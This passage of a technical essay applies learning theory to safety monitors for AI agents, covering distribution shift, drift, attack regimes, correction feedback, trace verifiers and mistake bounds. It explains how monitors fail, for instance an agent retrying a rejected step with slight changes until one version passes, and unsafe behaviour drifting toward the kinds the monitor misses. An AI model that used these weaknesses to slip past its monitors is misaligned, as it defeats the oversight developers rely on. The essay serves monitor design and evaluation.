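error on new agent ≤ error on old agent + ½D + 4√((2d ln(2u) + ln(2/δ))/u) + λ.

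- The error on the old agent is the quantity that all the earlier bounds control. More labelled episodes from the old agent reduce it.
- ½D measures how differently the two agents behave, as far as this class of monitors can tell. For any two monitors, compare how often they disagree on the old agent's episodes and on the new agent's. ½D is the largest such difference in the data.
- The square root allows for chance in estimating D from u episodes of each agent. These episodes need no labels.
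- λ is the smallest sum of errors on the two agents that any single monitor in the class achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the monitor that achieves λ. On the new agent, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement differs by at most ½D between the two agents. On the old agent, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding h*'s error rate on the new agent, ½D, and both monitors' error rates on the old agent gives the bound.

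Labelling more of the old agent's episodes can therefore reduce only one term in the bound, the error on the old agent. If that error is 0.05, ½D is 0.10 and λ is 0.02, the bound is 0.17, ignoring the chance term. More old episodes can't bring it below 0.12, the sum of ½D and λ.

The e-mail tool raises D. Two monitors that differ only in their weight for e-mail always agree on the old agent's episodes but may disagree on 10% of the new agent's, so this alone can bring ½D to 0.10. A change in what counts as unsafe raises λ. Suppose a company starts allowing its agent to delete virtual machines without asking, and no feature records the permission. If such deletions occur in 5% of each agent's episodes, any monitor will be wrong about them for one agent or the other, so λ is at least 0.05. Detecting this requires labels from the new agent.

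Estimating D is also hard. The linear monitor needs about 23 million unlabelled episodes from each agent to bring the chance term down to 0.05. Finding the pair of linear rules whose rate of disagreement differs most between the agents is computationally intractable, so Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two agents' episodes apart. As in the earlier test for mixing, an accuracy of A gives an estimated lower limit of 2A − 1, here for ½D. The agents may still differ if the accuracy is low.

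One experiment tested this by using Amazon reviews of other products to help classify clothing reviews as positive or negative. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound's numerical value was useless. But products more distant from clothing did lead to higher errors, as the theory predicts.

A developer who has some labelled episodes from the new agent can train on both sets, giving a total weight of α to the error on new episodes and 1 − α to the error on old ones. Ben-David and colleagues derive the best α from a simplified form of their bound. If ½D, its chance term and λ add up to A, old episodes stop being useful once there are d/A² new ones. With 1,000 old episodes, d = 101 and A = 0.2, the formula gives:

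| Labelled episodes from the new agent | Best α | Weight of one new episode relative to one old one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 0.52 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 2,525 or more | 1 | Old episodes get no weight |

At A = 0.5, the limit is only about 400 new episodes. In the clothing reviews, the α that minimised an approximate bound also gave a low test error.

Some theorists instead let the learner refuse to produce a monitor when it detects a harmful shift. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that such learners sometimes need many more examples than learning on a single known distribution requires.

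### A target that drifts

An agent can also change gradually, as its developer adjusts the instructions and its users bring new tasks. The standard model assumes that no event's probability changes by more than Δ from one labelled episode to the next. The developer trains on the r most recent episodes. Increasing r reduces the noise that comes from a small sample, but it adds older episodes that may no longer represent how the agent behaves.

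Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give the excess error, up to constants, as

√(d/r) + rΔ.

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives r = (d/(4Δ²))^(1/3), and the error is then of order (dΔ)^(1/3). If some monitor in the class is perfect at every moment, d/r replaces √(d/r), the best window is √(d/Δ), and the error is of order √(dΔ). No method can improve on either rate in general. With d = 101 and all constants set to one:

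| Drift per labelled episode (Δ) | Best window, no perfect monitor | Excess error | Best window, perfect monitor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 29,300 | 0.09 | 10,100 | 0.02 |
| 0.00001 | 6,300 | 0.19 | 3,200 | 0.06 |
| 0.0001 | 1,400 | 0.41 | 1,000 | 0.20 |

For a given Δ, training on episodes older than the window does more harm than good, so a larger archive doesn't help. Labelling faster reduces the error because the agent changes less between one labelled episode and the next. To halve the error, the developer must label four times as many episodes per month if some monitor is always perfect, and eight times as many if none is. If the agent didn't change, only two and four times as many would be needed.

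Random labelling errors fall between these two cases. In *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) prove that the better rate of √(dΔ) still holds under the Massart noise described earlier, but the method that achieves it can take exponential time. For linear rules with a margin, they give a fast algorithm whose error grows as Δ^(1/3). They also give evidence that no fast algorithm can do better, though it depends on an unproven conjecture.

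A developer rarely knows Δ, so Mazzetto and Upfal choose the window without it. They start with the most recent episode and keep doubling the window. Before going from r episodes to 2r, they check whether any monitor's error rate on the last 2r episodes differs from its rate on the last r by more than chance would explain. If so, the distribution has moved, and they stop. The resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee, but the check requires searching the whole class of monitors.

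Updates to an agent are usually sudden. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) allows the correct labelling rule to change by any amount at any time, while the distribution of inputs stays fixed. If some monitor in the class is perfect at each point in time, the paper's error bound is roughly the average change over the window plus d/r, where d is the VC dimension of the class and r is the number of episodes in the window. Suppose an update changed the correct verdict on a share J of episodes, and the developer has m labelled episodes from after the update and k from before. The bound is roughly (kJ + d)/(m + k) with all the episodes and d/m with only the new ones, so including the old episodes lowers the bound only if m is below d/J. With d = 101 and J = 0.1, they lower it until the developer has about 1,000 new episodes.

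*Finite sample learning of moving targets* (Vertovec, Margellos and Prandini, 2024) gives a bound with explicit constants. If earlier labelling rules disagree with the next one on an average share μ of inputs, the error is guaranteed to be at most 4μ + ε. For the linear monitor with μ = 0.01 and ε = δ = 0.05, it takes 133,000 labelled examples to guarantee an error of at most 9%. More examples reduce ε, but not the 4% that comes from changes in the labelling rule.

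### Shifts between regimes

Some changes come and go. An agent that reads web pages may work undisturbed for months and then meet a wave of pages in which attackers have planted instructions. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, models an environment that switches at random between a calm regime and a crisis. Let π be the crisis share in training and q the probability of a crisis in the next period, given that the present is calm. Then

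error in use − error in training mixture = (q − π) × (error in crisis − error in calm).

A monitor that errs on 2% of ordinary episodes and 30% of episodes under attack has an overall error rate of 2.3% if 1% of the episodes in the data are under attack. If 10% of episodes in use are under attack, its overall error rate is 4.8%.

The full bound replaces the difference between the two errors with ½D + λ, calculated between calm and crisis. It also adds the training error, a measure of the class's capacity, and an allowance for correlation over time. For 50,000 consecutive steps of the earlier two-state process, that allowance alone is 0.22.

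If the training data includes no crisis, some excess error is unavoidable. Two environments may look identical in calm periods but require opposite labels for the episodes that occur only in a crisis. The learner can do no better than guess at random on those episodes, however many calm ones it has. Poudel puts the unavoidable excess error at q × ½D, but this argument supports only half of that.

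Poudel tested the bound's penalty on 25 years of data from ten stock-market indices. The penalty had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual change in error when Poudel calculated it using the crisis share that later occurred, partly because the same difference in crisis shares enters both quantities. The correlation was only 0.08 when Poudel calculated the penalty from training data alone, so it didn't predict failures.

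### Feedback from the monitor to the agent

A monitor can itself cause an agent to behave differently from the agent in the training data. As Balcan and colleagues note, a language model that learns its step was rejected may change the step slightly and retry until a version passes. If each new version of an unsafe action has an independent 5% chance of passing, the agent has a better than even chance of getting one past the monitor within 14 attempts. The error measured on recorded episodes, in which nothing had rejected the agent's steps, is a poor guide to this risk.

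Developers also use flagged episodes to correct the agent. A simple model shows how this affects the supply of examples. Suppose that after k corrected examples, the agent's rate of unsafe episodes is c/k for some constant c. The next unsafe episode then takes k/c episodes to arrive on average. Reaching k examples takes about

(1 + 2 + … + k)/c ≈ k²/(2c)

episodes. Calling this total t and solving for k gives k ≈ √(2ct), so the unsafe rate after t episodes is

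c/k ≈ √(c/(2t)).

If every episode had supplied an example, the rate would be c/t. For c = 1, the two differ enormously:

| Corrected examples | Unsafe rate | Episodes needed | Rate if every episode supplied an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 50 | 2% |
| 100 | 1% | 5,000 | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 500,000 | 0.0002% |

Halving the unsafe rate takes twice as many examples but four times as many episodes. If the rate falls only as c/√k, the same calculation gives a rate proportional to t^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many episodes.

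The model assumes that the developer finds every unsafe episode, that each correction works and causes no new problem, and that the tasks stay the same. It also assumes that the c/k rule, which resembles the realizable rate for independent examples, holds even though each correction changes the distribution of the next example. If the monitor catches only a random quarter of unsafe episodes, the unsafe rate after t episodes is twice what it would be if the monitor caught them all.

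However, the misses are unlikely to be random. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million episodes are unsafe, and the monitor catches 900 of them. Corrections to the agent then eliminate 95% of unsafe episodes of the kinds the monitor catches and none of the kinds it misses. In another million episodes, 145 are unsafe, and the monitor misses 100 of them. Its miss rate has risen from 10% to 69%, although neither the monitor nor the tasks have changed. Testing the monitor on the old unsafe episodes would still give a miss rate of 10%.

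*Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) derives a more general bound for drift that includes feedback. Over t rounds, the bound is the sum of a sampling term proportional to 1/√t and a penalty proportional to the distribution's average movement per round. The penalty disappears in the long run only if that average falls toward zero.

### Verifiers that hold for any trace

Balcan and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee to deal with this feedback. For most problems, a trustable verifier must correctly judge every possible trace, meaning any sequence of steps that anyone might submit. For a coding agent, a problem is a task together with its starting files and permissions. The guarantee holds even if the agent changes completely between training and use, as long as the problems still come from the same distribution.

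The training data are randomly drawn tasks with correct traces from a gold-standard source. If each task has at most k correct traces and the source supplies all of them, the learner can generate negative examples itself. It cuts off each correct trace at every point, adds each possible next step that no correct trace takes there, and labels the results faulty. A verifier that classifies all of these correctly will also reject any other faulty trace, because every faulty trace has a first step where it departs from the correct ones.

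For N verifiers, one of which is perfect, the number of tasks needed is again (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε, or 120 for the 20 prompts. For a class of VC dimension d, it is of order

(d log(kTS) + log(1/δ))/ε,

where S is the number of possible steps at each point.

Many tasks have too many correct traces to list. Suppose the source supplies one random correct trace per task, and the verifier must accept at least a share 1 − η of correct traces while still rejecting every faulty one. Balcan and colleagues accept a trace only if every verifier consistent with the training data accepts it. Since the perfect verifier is always among these, no faulty trace gets through. The number of tasks that guarantees enough acceptances is

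(N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(ηε),

which grows with N and not with its logarithm:

| Verifiers in the class | Few correct traces, all supplied | Many correct traces, one supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 6,700 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 278,000 |

The table uses ε = δ = η = 0.05. The linear growth is unavoidable for some classes. Suppose all traces fall into N groups, and verifier i rejects exactly the traces in group i. One group is faulty, and the learner sees only correct traces. Each example rules out only one group as the faulty one, so the learner needs on the order of N examples before it can safely accept even half of the correct traces.

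In some classes, combining two verifiers so that both must accept always gives another verifier in the class. For these classes, d replaces N up to constant factors. Lists of permitted commands are one such class, since the commands that two lists share form another list. With 100 possible commands there are 2^100 lists, but d is only 100. Linear rules are not such a class, because the region that two of them both accept is usually a wedge, which no single linear rule can describe.

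Coding agents fit the assumptions poorly. If S is the earlier count of 10^1,000 possible texts of 200 tokens, the linear monitor would need about 4.7 million tasks with the bound's constants set to one, since the bound depends on S only through its logarithm. But the learner would also have to generate a negative example for nearly every possible command at every step. The observation in each step is a further difficulty because the agent doesn't choose it, and a gold-standard source would need a correct continuation for every output a command might produce.

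A gold-standard source is just as hard to find. An expert can record one good way to repair a program, but there may be thousands of others. If the developer treats the recorded ways as a complete list, the verifier will reject an agent that reads two files in the opposite order from the recording. An agent restricted to a few fixed operations, such as issuing refunds from a form, would come closer to meeting the requirements.

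### Mistake bounds without a distribution

Online learning does not assume that episodes are drawn from a distribution. They arrive one at a time in any order, even one chosen by an opponent. The monitor gives a verdict on each episode, then receives the correct label and may adjust. A mistake bound limits the number of wrong verdicts on any sequence that some monitor in the class would label perfectly.

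For N monitors, the learner can take a majority vote among those that have made no mistake so far. Each wrong vote eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or four for the 20 prompts. The Perceptron also makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes however the agent changes, as long as one linear rule keeps its margin on every episode.

The best possible mistake bound is the Littlestone dimension, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988. In each round, an opponent presents an episode, labels it the opposite of the learner's verdict, and uses that label to choose the next episode. The dimension is the largest number of rounds for which the opponent can do this, whatever the learner predicts, while some monitor in the class still fits all the labels. The opponent can therefore force that many mistakes. A learner can avoid making more by always predicting the label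 that would leave the remaining monitors with the larger Littlestone dimension, because each mistake then lowers the dimension by at least one.

A threshold on a single risk score has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension. If episodes are independent and some threshold perfectly separates safe from unsafe ones, the developer can flag every score at or above the lowest unsafe score seen, and 59 episodes are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. In the online setting, an opponent starts with a score of 0.5. If the monitor passes it, the opponent declares it unsafe and next presents 0.25. If the monitor flags it, the opponent declares it safe and next presents 0.75. Each answer halves the interval in which the threshold can lie but never empties it, so the opponent can force mistakes forever.

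The opponent can force mistakes indefinitely only if scores have unlimited precision. If scores have three decimal places, there are only about 1,000 distinct thresholds, and majority voting makes at most ten mistakes. Linear rules also have infinite Littlestone dimension, but a margin limits the number of mistakes in a similar way.

Balcan and colleagues give an example of a verifier whose only mistakes are false alarms. Each step is a vector with d coordinates, and it is valid if it is a combination of the problem's vectors and some hidden ones. In the simplest case, the hidden vectors are at right angles to the problem's vectors, and the verifier accepts only combinations of the problem's vectors and directions it has already learned. It never accepts an invalid step, and it learns a new direction from each valid step it rejects, so it makes at most d mistakes.

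Mistake bounds still require one fixed rule in the class to be correct throughout, so a change in what users permit can invalidate them. They also don't limit when the mistakes happen or how much harm they do, and a single missed episode may be one where the agent deletes a company's files. The learner must also receive the correct label after every mistake, which won't happen if a developer reviews only flagged episodes, because they will never see the unsafe ones the monitor missed.
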